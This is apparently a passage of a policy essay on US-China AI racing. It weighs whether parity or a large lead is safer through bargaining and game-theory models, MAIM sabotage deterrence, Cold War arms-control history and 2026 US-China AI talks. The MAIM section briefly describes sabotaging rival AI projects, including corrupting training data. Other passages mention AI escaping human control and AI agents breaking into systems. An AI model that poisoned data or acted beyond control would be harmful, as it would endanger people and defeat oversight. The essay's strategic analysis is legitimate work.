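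Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. Their advice is easiest to follow for measures that have other uses. Protecting models against theft, for example, also keeps them away from criminals, so it is worth doing even if it annoys China. Cutting off China's supply of chips is more openly an attempt to hold it back. In *The Race to What?*, the educator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

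### The case that seeking dominance defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that pursues dominance through superintelligence undermines its own security. They start from two beliefs that motivate such a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a state that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack its rival's project first. States that hurry to avoid losing are also more likely to build an AI they cannot control. Even if the United States won safely, it would be exposed to a coup by the few people who controlled the AI.

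Their argument creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety. A small lead leaves too little time for safety work, while a large one may convince the follower that the leader will soon be able to dominate it. Gan's results make the dilemma worse, because in them a unilateral pause greatly reduces the risk only if the leader can later end the danger from the follower's AI. The power to do that is very close to the dominance the follower fears.

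Supporters of a lead could reply that they want time for safety work, not dominance. Amodei wrote in 2025 that his goal was to keep authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine. But he also wrote in the same essay that the United States and its allies might take a commanding and long-lasting lead. China could not check which of these aims a future American government would pursue.

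Defenders of a large American lead could also reply that China will not panic over a technology it does not yet consider decisive, which fits Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not determined to race. China's lack of alarm makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also makes a large American lead less necessary. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if an AI takeoff began in the United States.

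A better reply is that parity may be no safer. If Amodei is right that China could turn equal AI into military superiority, the United States would not gain security by letting China catch up. This is a serious objection to giving up a lead while continuing to race. It is a weaker objection to Katzke and Futerman's recommendation that both countries stop racing and cooperate to control the development of superintelligence. The United States could do that without first letting China catch up, but it would need some assurance that China had stopped too.

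## Parity and the risk of attack between states

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack while it still can. Near-parity could make an attack less likely, because neither state is about to win, or more likely, because each can easily imagine the other winning. Long before AI, scholars of international relations were arguing over whether war is more likely between equals or between a strong state and a weak one.

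### Equality and war

Balance-of-power theory holds that equal power deters war. If two states are about equally strong, neither can count on victory, so each limits its demands. Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer both thought this was true even in a world with only two great powers.

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's power-transition theory holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state, because the challenger then has a realistic chance of winning. In this theory, a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, since a much weaker one would be foolish to resist. If the theory applies to AI, the dangerous time is when China catches up with the United States.

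Statistical studies of past wars have not settled the dispute. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) lists several that contradict one another. Siverson and Tennefoss found that equality was safer, while Kim and Moul each found that it was safer for one side to be much stronger. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either very equal or very unequal, which would make a moderate lead the most dangerous.

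### Powell's answer

Powell argues that the risk of war depends on the mismatch between each state's power and its benefits from the existing order. Parity matters only because it affects this mismatch. When one state grows stronger relative to its rival, the rival becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but the stronger state also demands more. These two effects change the risk of war in opposite directions.

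In his model, two states bargain over territory, and either can attack instead of accepting an offer. Suppose state A holds 70 units of territory and state B holds 30, but B has grown strong enough to have an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all 100 units. War would also harm each state, and neither knows how much harm the other would suffer, only that it is equally likely to be equivalent to losing anywhere from 0 to 100 units.

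B can expect 50 units minus its cost of war if it fights, so it prefers war to its present 30 units if that cost is below 20. A therefore sees a 20 percent chance that B will attack if A offers no concession. If A offered to raise B's share to 40, B would attack only if its cost were below 10. But A would probably be giving up ten units unnecessarily, since B would probably have accepted 30. A makes a concession only if its own cost of war is above 60. Averaged over all of A's possible costs, the chance of war is 16 percent.

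Let d be the difference between a state's chance of winning a war and its share of the territory. In this version of the model, the chance of war is d − d² until d reaches 0.5, and 25 percent beyond that. The table shows some results.

| A's chance of winning a war | Chance of war if A holds 50 units | Chance of war if A holds 70 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% |
| 70% | 16% | 0 |
| 95% | 25% | 19% |

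Equal power is safe if the states share the territory equally and dangerous if they do not. When A holds 70 units of territory, the risk of attack rises both when B catches up in power and when A pulls far ahead. This may explain why the statistical studies disagree, because they generally did not account for how states had divided the benefits.

The exact percentages depend on the assumed costs, but Powell shows that, under much more general conditions, war is least likely when power matches benefits. His result depends more on how the states bargain. In James Fearon's model, where one state seizes something and its rival must accept the loss or fight, the balance of power has no effect on the chance of war. A sudden AI breakthrough might resemble such a seizure more than a negotiation.

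### Applying the model to AI

Power in Powell's model means the chance of winning a war, which AI benchmarks do not measure. China could match American AI models and still have weaker military forces. But the mismatch between each country's power and what it already has would grow if AI made China much stronger while the United States kept most of its present advantages in Asia, or if AI made the United States much stronger and Washington demanded more. Near-parity in AI is therefore safest if it leaves the military balance roughly in line with what each country already has.

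Nuclear weapons reduce the danger by making war extremely destructive. In Powell's model, if each state knew that war would do at least 30 units of damage to the other, a mismatch smaller than 30 would not lead to war. AI could therefore do more harm by weakening nuclear deterrence than by shifting the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

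Fearon doubts this in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He expects states to find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues, who report his argument, reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A state falling behind might also hand launch decisions to AI to make sure it could retaliate, leaving people less time to correct a mistake.

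### When a lead today means power tomorrow

Powell's model holds power fixed, but the main fear in an AI race is that power will shift. Fearon studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997). A state that gives up territory today may be weaker in later negotiations, so a concession that would otherwise keep the peace can look too dangerous to make. Taiwan is a clear example because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Controlling it would affect who could build the best AI later, so an AI race gives both rivals another reason to fight over it.

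The follower also has to worry about how the leader will use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince the follower that it would respect the follower's sovereignty. The follower sees the leader's signal and then decides whether to attack before the leader gains the advantage.

A simple example shows why a promise may not be enough. Suppose A and B each hold 50 units and have an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all 100 units, but each side would lose 20 from the fighting, so going to war now is worth 30 units to each. If A later gains a decisive advantage, it could take everything. B would accept a guarantee of 31 units instead of fighting, and A would be willing to give one, but nothing would force A to keep its word once it had the advantage. If B expects A either to leave it all 50 of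 its units or to take them all, B will wait only if it thinks the chance of restraint is at least 60 percent. A signal of restraint helps only if an aggressive leading state would lose too much by sending it.

Near-parity can make B more willing to wait rather than attack, because B might win the race itself. Suppose the state that finishes first would take all 100 units, and B would get 30 by fighting. In an even race, waiting is worth 50 to B, so it waits. If B has only a 10 percent chance of finishing first, waiting is worth 10, so it attacks. In this example, B is willing to wait if its chance of winning the race is at least 30 percent.

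But a close race may also lead both states to neglect safety, which makes waiting less attractive. If there is more than a 40 percent chance that the winner loses control of its AI and both states lose everything, an even race is worth less than 30 to B. B would prefer war if war would stop the race. Parity therefore protects against preventive attack only if the states do not think the race is too dangerous.

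The leader may also want to attack, to stop a follower from catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States was far ahead in both cases, so a large lead does not remove the temptation to attack. But it did not attack either country, which suggests that governments often accept a dangerous shift in power instead of starting a war.

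### Whether governments would attack over AI

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's program. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. These reasons would weaken if one country's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

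Beliefs about AI could matter as much as the size of the lead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to strike. According to the newsletter Import AI, it concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning governments about superintelligence may lead them to take loss of control seriously, but it may also persuade them that they cannot let a rival finish first.

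China may be less alarmed than the size of the American lead suggests. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, predicts that China will watch American AI projects closely, and says American security is probably not good enough to prevent this. But it notes that more of China's influential figures seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

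Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states deter any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. They argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival could either dominate everyone or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

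A state could sabotage a rival's AI project in escalating steps. Its spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data so that the model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data center's power supply or cooling, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

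States have sabotaged rivals' dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but they are weak evidence that threatening it would deter anyone. None of the three target countries stopped its nuclear program because it feared sabotage, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

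MAIM can work only if each state can see its rival's project well enough to know when to act, and can attack it, so that its threat is credible. Neither condition strictly requires parity in AI, because a country with weak models may still have good spies and missiles. But a very large lead could undermine both, because the leader might use its AI to strengthen its cyber defenses, or finish its project before its rival understood what was happening.

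On Gan's growth path, a state that noticed the takeoff only when capability was halfway to its final level would have three months to confirm the intelligence, choose a target and carry out the sabotage. A rival with similar systems might recognize the signs earlier.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project by hiding it underground. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They would also put data centers far from cities and use inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services.

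Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) conflicts with the idea that a large lead is safe because it gives the leader time for safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no superpower would accept being far behind in AI. Under MAIM, a leader that paused to do this work might still face sabotage, because its rival would see the lead but could not be sure why the leader had paused.

### Objections to MAIM

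*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of attack is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

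Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, because hackers could disable a single project. This is a good argument if the project depends on a few data centers or one long training run. It is weaker if the developer keeps copies of its model and can restart after fixing the damage, because sabotage would then only delay the project. Physical attacks on data centers are no longer hypothetical, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons.

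Secret sabotage also has a drawback as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a developer might mistake an attack for bad luck. That makes retaliation less likely, but a government that does not know it was attacked has no reason to fear another attack. To deter future projects, the saboteur would have to reveal the sabotage, which would bring back the risk of escalation.

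Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that assists human researchers from a fully autonomous process in which AI systems design their successors. The autonomous process could serve as the threshold for an attack. But AI already does part of the work at leading companies, and the human share may shrink gradually, so a spy could have trouble telling whether people still made the important decisions. The threshold would be most useful if inspectors could look inside the companies, because an error by either side could start a war.

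Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give deterrence qualified support as an alternative to racing, but consider it unstable if missile strikes are the only sabotage that would still work. The trailing state would then have to choose between letting its rival win and bombing a nuclear power. Better cyber defenses would normally protect AI from thieves and criminals, but they could also make this choice more likely by blocking cyber sabotage.

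*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive a rival's advances instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, falling behind would be less frightening and a preventive attack less tempting. But a more resilient AI industry would also be harder to sabotage, so the strategy could weaken the mutual vulnerability that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires.

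### The missile gap

States may also attack or build up their forces because they misjudge who is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of the danger the next month. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". The table compares American intelligence estimates with the true numbers.

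| Estimate or true number | Long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 estimate of what the Soviet Union could have in 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 estimate of what it could have in 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate of Soviet launchers | 10 to 25 |
| True Soviet number in 1961 | 4 |
| True American number in 1961 | 40 |

The United States did not attack, but its mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead contributed to a rapid buildup that gave it a large lead. Historians commonly count that lead among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

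A few years earlier, Americans had made a similar mistake about bombers. In 1956 an American spy plane photographed the bombers at one Soviet base, and analysts estimated the size of the whole fleet from the number in the photographs, not realizing that the whole fleet was at that base. The US Air Force responded by greatly expanding its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

Spy planes and satellites eventually corrected both errors, because bombers and missiles are visible from above. Satellites can photograph data centers, but they cannot show how capable the models inside are. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. Each side could then believe it had a good chance of winning.

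Some groups also benefit from exaggerating a rival's strength. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because much of the lobbying that presents China as racing toward superintelligence comes from technology companies. These companies know more about AI than most officials and gain if the government responds with money or lighter regulation.

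The table shows how errors in estimating a capability gap affect near-equals. It gives the chance that at least one of two states is alarmed, assuming that a state becomes alarmed if it estimates that it is more than six points behind. The two states' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them smaller than the typical error listed.

| True gap | Typical error of 6 points | Typical error of 3 points |
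|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 5% |
| 12 points | 84% | 98% |

Near-parity is safer than a large lead here, even when the estimates are poor. Better information makes equal states much less likely to panic but makes a follower that really is 12 points behind slightly more likely to be alarmed.

The advantage of parity shrinks if states fear even a tiny deficit, as they might if they expected a takeoff to begin soon. If two equal states each became alarmed whenever they seemed more than one point behind, and their estimates of the gap were typically off by six points, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one was alarmed and a 19 percent chance that both were, each believing the other was ahead.

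## Whether near-equals can agree to slow down

If two rivals slowed down together, both could do more safety work and neither would lose ground to the other. Game theorists disagree about whether near-parity makes such an agreement easier. A power with a small lead gives up less by agreeing, but it has less time to react if its rival cheats.

### When a leader waits for its rival

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a standstill (0) to top speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do, and determines how capable an AI can be without danger. If the more capable AI passes this limit, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both companies' profits.

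A leader at the safe limit can keep its AI safe by slowing to the speed of safety progress. The follower races until it catches up, and from then on both companies advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Alternatively, both race at top speed forever.

Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow as its own AI improves, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's improves, and g the speed of safety progress. The outcome depends on the effective risk, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safe limit exactly as costly as the actual, changing rate does. There are two cutoffs:

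- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If the risk is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. When two companies are level, their profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace, so racing is worthwhile if the risk is below the 0.5 of growth it adds. A leader that paces while its follower races loses 1.0 of growth, because its profits stop growing altogether. It would therefore slow down against a rival that never stops racing only if the risk were above 1.0.

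Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. The leader's capability is 0.20, which is the safe limit, and the follower's is 0.10. The table gives the value of the leader's future profits as a multiple of its current rate of profit. The first figure is calculated from their formulas.

| What the companies do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and both pace once they are level | 0.370 |
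| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows down, but both race once they are level | 0.340 |

The leader should wait if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, and race otherwise. This resembles a trust dilemma. Both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone.

A leader loses less by waiting when the gap is small. With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead, roughly three times the lead in the example, would do better to race forever than to slow down at once and let its rival draw level. If the companies start level at the safe limit, neither has to give up a lead.

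Faster safety progress also helps. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The companies would then give up less growth by staying within the safe limit.

This is a strong argument that parity can make restraint easier, but it would be hard to apply to the United States and China. An American government would have to let China catch up, which is the opposite of its policy. The model also applies the same safe limit to both companies, so the follower's AI is no more dangerous than the leader's was at the same level. If the follower had weaker safeguards, as DeepSeek did in CAISI's tests, waiting for it would be riskier.

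### How hidden models make pacing harder

In this model, each company paces partly because its rival would respond to cheating by racing. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a company can race for a while before its rival notices. When safety progress is half of top speed, each month of secret racing gives the cheater a lead of half a month of full-speed work, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

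Suppose the risk is 0.9 whenever a deployed AI is past the safe limit. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing is then worth 0.400 to each of two evenly matched companies. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.382 if the rival takes 0.3 units of time to notice. If the rival takes longer than about 0.61 units, cheating is the better choice and the companies can't sustain pacing. For comparison, the follower in the earlier example needed 0.2 units to catch up.

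Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. If the risk drops to 0.7, the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from 0.61 units to about 0.2. If the risk is at least 1.0, pacing can survive any delay, because even a company that expects to escape detection would rather not take the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. This helps with pacing only if a rival learns the evaluators' findings soon enough to respond.

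### The response window

Gan considers an agreement in which two countries pause capability research but continue safety research. If both comply, they can pause for longer than a leader could alone. In his main simulation, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause would be 79 percent.

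The danger is that one country will secretly resume research. The other country then has a limited time, called the response window, to detect the advance and respond before it becomes decisive. If the follower cheats, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

Gan assigns illustrative payoffs to the possible outcomes, before the cost of monitoring.

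| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own program, and both get a payoff of 1.0. A cheater that escapes detection gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of detection within the window is about 32 percent or more.

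A 32 percent chance would not satisfy a cautious government, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, that much monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The window for detecting cheating shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. Their AI stays the same, but both keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later can do research faster and catch up sooner. To keep the same chance of detection in a shorter window, inspectors must work more intensively, which costs more. The table gives each country's payoff from the agreement after it pays for enough monitoring. Racing without an agreement is worth 1.0.

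| Months since the pause began | Response window, in months | Payoff from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months. Those 19 months are far short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed in its Plan A. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The agreement would last only 11 months either if the leader needed two months to restart its program or if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

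These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they do not predict how long a real treaty would last. The reason the window shrinks applies more generally, and it suggests that a pause on research should also limit new data centers, because a slower buildup of chips would leave more time to respond.

An agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do the same amount of safety research. A joint pause would then be less dangerous, so each country would have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's example, this requirement extends the agreement from 19 months to about 25.

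### Closeness in capability and in computing power

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader because it depends mostly on copying. A follower with the same gap but as much computing power as the leader could rely on its own research and would catch up in 4.4 months.

Deterring this stronger follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 divided by 4.4). That would cost each country about 2.3, more than the 1.5 it would gain from cooperation, so neither would agree. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

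A further problem for equal rivals is that a country that cheats moves ahead as soon as it resumes research. If a slight lead were enough to dominate its rival, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating, so an agreement between equals is possible only if dominance requires a larger lead. The table measures that lead by how much progress a country would make at full speed from the start of the takeoff.

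| Lead needed to dominate | How long an agreement between equals lasts |
|---|---|
| 6 months of progress | It cannot start |
| 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months |
| 18 months (the whole takeoff) | 23 months |

An agreement between equals can therefore outlast the 19 months in the main example. But the two cases aren't directly comparable, because in the main example the follower's advance is decisive as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. Gan points out that the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage, and the main threat to the agreement would be cheating by the leader. So in this model, the harm from parity depends heavily on how large a lead one side needs to dominate the other.

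Equal bargaining power helps an agreement to slow down last longer. In Gan's main example, each country gets half the control that the winner of a race would gain, and the agreement lasts 19 months. If the leader could expect 60 percent, the agreement would last about three months, because the follower would get less from preserving its weaker position and would be more tempted to cheat.

The 4.4-month case does not describe China today, because China has far less computing power than the United States. It could become relevant if China built enough chips of its own.

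### A gap neither too small nor too large

A leader could also offer technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines such an agreement. The follower gives up research toward transformative AI, which would give its owner a powerful and lasting advantage. In return, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant.

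Under the agreement, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Both states face fewer accidents because only the leader tests new discoveries. If either breaks the agreement, both return to racing.

In one example, the agreement works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The follower would rather race if it is only one discovery behind, because it has a good chance of overtaking. The leader would rather race if it is three or more ahead, because it is likely to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

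The Goldilocks effect does not always occur. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without an agreement. If they are worth a great deal, both states race regardless of the gap. The effect occurs when ordinary advances are moderately valuable and losing the race to transformative AI would be very harmful. In the example, reducing the harm of losing from 4 to 1 makes a sharing agreement impossible at any gap. The follower would accept one, but the leader would refuse because it would have too little to fear from a race.

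Paying the follower to stop would often be less reliable than sharing technology. If the leader paid while continuing its own research, the gap would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that expected this would refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

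Stafford and Trager find that sharing can sometimes work even if the leader cannot detect secret research. This is most likely when transformative AI is many discoveries away, or when accidents are frequent or costly. The follower then has little to gain from cheating, and an accident could expose the cheating. Near the end of a race, these conditions would be much less likely to hold.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear energy and other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers made this offer because several countries could soon have built bombs. Most countries without bombs accepted because they wanted the help and were not too close to having bombs of their own.

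The example is only partly convincing. Some scholars deny that the United States meant the treaty as an exchange, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to pursue weapons. The treaty also came after the nuclear powers had won the race to build the bomb. Asking China to give up on transformative AI before anyone has built it would be a much larger demand, especially since President Trump does not want to share the American lead.

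### Why the models disagree

The models give the follower different things in return for restraint, and they also differ in how quickly a party can discover cheating.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan | Stafford and Trager |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the gap | The follower draws level | It stays fixed while both pause | It stays fixed while the leader shares technology |
| What a party loses if its rival gets ahead | Some of its profits | Its strategic position | Possibly the race to transformative AI |
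| How a party learns of cheating | Immediately, or after a fixed delay | Through costly inspections that may fail | Immediately in the main version |
| Effect of a smaller gap | The leader gives up less by waiting | Each side has less time to respond | The leader is more willing to agree, the follower less |

Agreement between near-equals depends first on whether a small lead can be decisive. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete for profits, so a rival's brief lead does limited harm, whereas countries in Gan's model could lose their strategic position when a rival overtakes them. If a brief lead in AI would not let a country dominate its rival, parity is much less of an obstacle to agreement.

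The second crux is whether each side can detect the other's progress. Being close makes retaliation quick and credible if progress is visible immediately, but it lets a cheater get ahead before anyone responds if progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden models comes close to Gan's result in this respect, although the model they start from gives much more reason for hope.

Greater danger can also make slowing down either easier or harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier because companies do not want to pass the safe limit. In Gan's, a race can be so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting than answer a rival's cheating with its own program, so the rival could cheat without fear of retaliation. With the 80 percent risk from his simulation, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the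 agreement lasts only until about the tenth month.

None of these models contradicts the finding by Roussel and colleagues that near-equals are most tempted to race when they have no agreement. A strong temptation to race can also mean that both sides would gain a great deal from stopping together. Parity may therefore increase the value of an agreement while making cheating harder to deter.

### The 1972 agreements

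The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Johnson proposed a freeze on such weapons. Soviet leaders rejected the freeze, which would have preserved their inferiority and required inspections they disliked.

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement restricted offensive missile launchers for five years.

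| Launchers under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Submarine-launched missiles, maximum | 710 | 950 |

The limits were unequal, but the United States had advantages that the agreement did not cover. It had more long-range bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, so rough parity in 1972 meant a balance of different strengths. Many American politicians still objected to the numbers, and Congress asked for equal limits in future treaties. In 1974 the two countries agreed on equal ceilings as the basis for their next treaty.

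Under the 1972 agreements, each country used its own satellites and other intelligence, not inspectors, to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons in ways that would impede it. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. Satellites were adequate because missile silos and submarines were large and took a long time to build.

Satellite images showed missile launchers, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. The 1972 Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to add thousands of warheads. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Inspectors might be able to count chips and data centers, but developers could still make their AI more capable by improving their algorithms.

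Later treaties covered weapons that were harder to see, so they needed on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted these inspections in 1987 for medium-range missiles and in 1991 for long-range weapons. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of verification for the 1991 treaty. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond. An AI agreement would need all three.

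This history supports the view that a follower will accept limits more readily once it has caught up, but it doesn't show that parity alone was enough. Both countries also wanted to save money and improve relations, and in 1972 neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building a few more missiles, because the other would still have had enough weapons to retaliate. In Gan's terms, the lead needed to dominate was very large and the response window was long. An AI agreement between equals would be much more fragile if a few months of secret research could be decisive.

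### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Before Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had talked about a formal way to communicate about risks. Arab48 (2026) reports that he mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

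On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

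The White House did not explain how the incident channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

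In November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and help each country warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, because inspectors need to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. But exchanging methods does not require either country to let the other examine its models.

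Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement. Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the understanding covers or how either country could check that the other was following it.

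When the two governments announced the dialogue, they cited dangers that both countries face whichever is ahead, and neither gave parity as a reason. In China, Trump said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and opposed "globalist regulation" of it. Bessent warned before the trip that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

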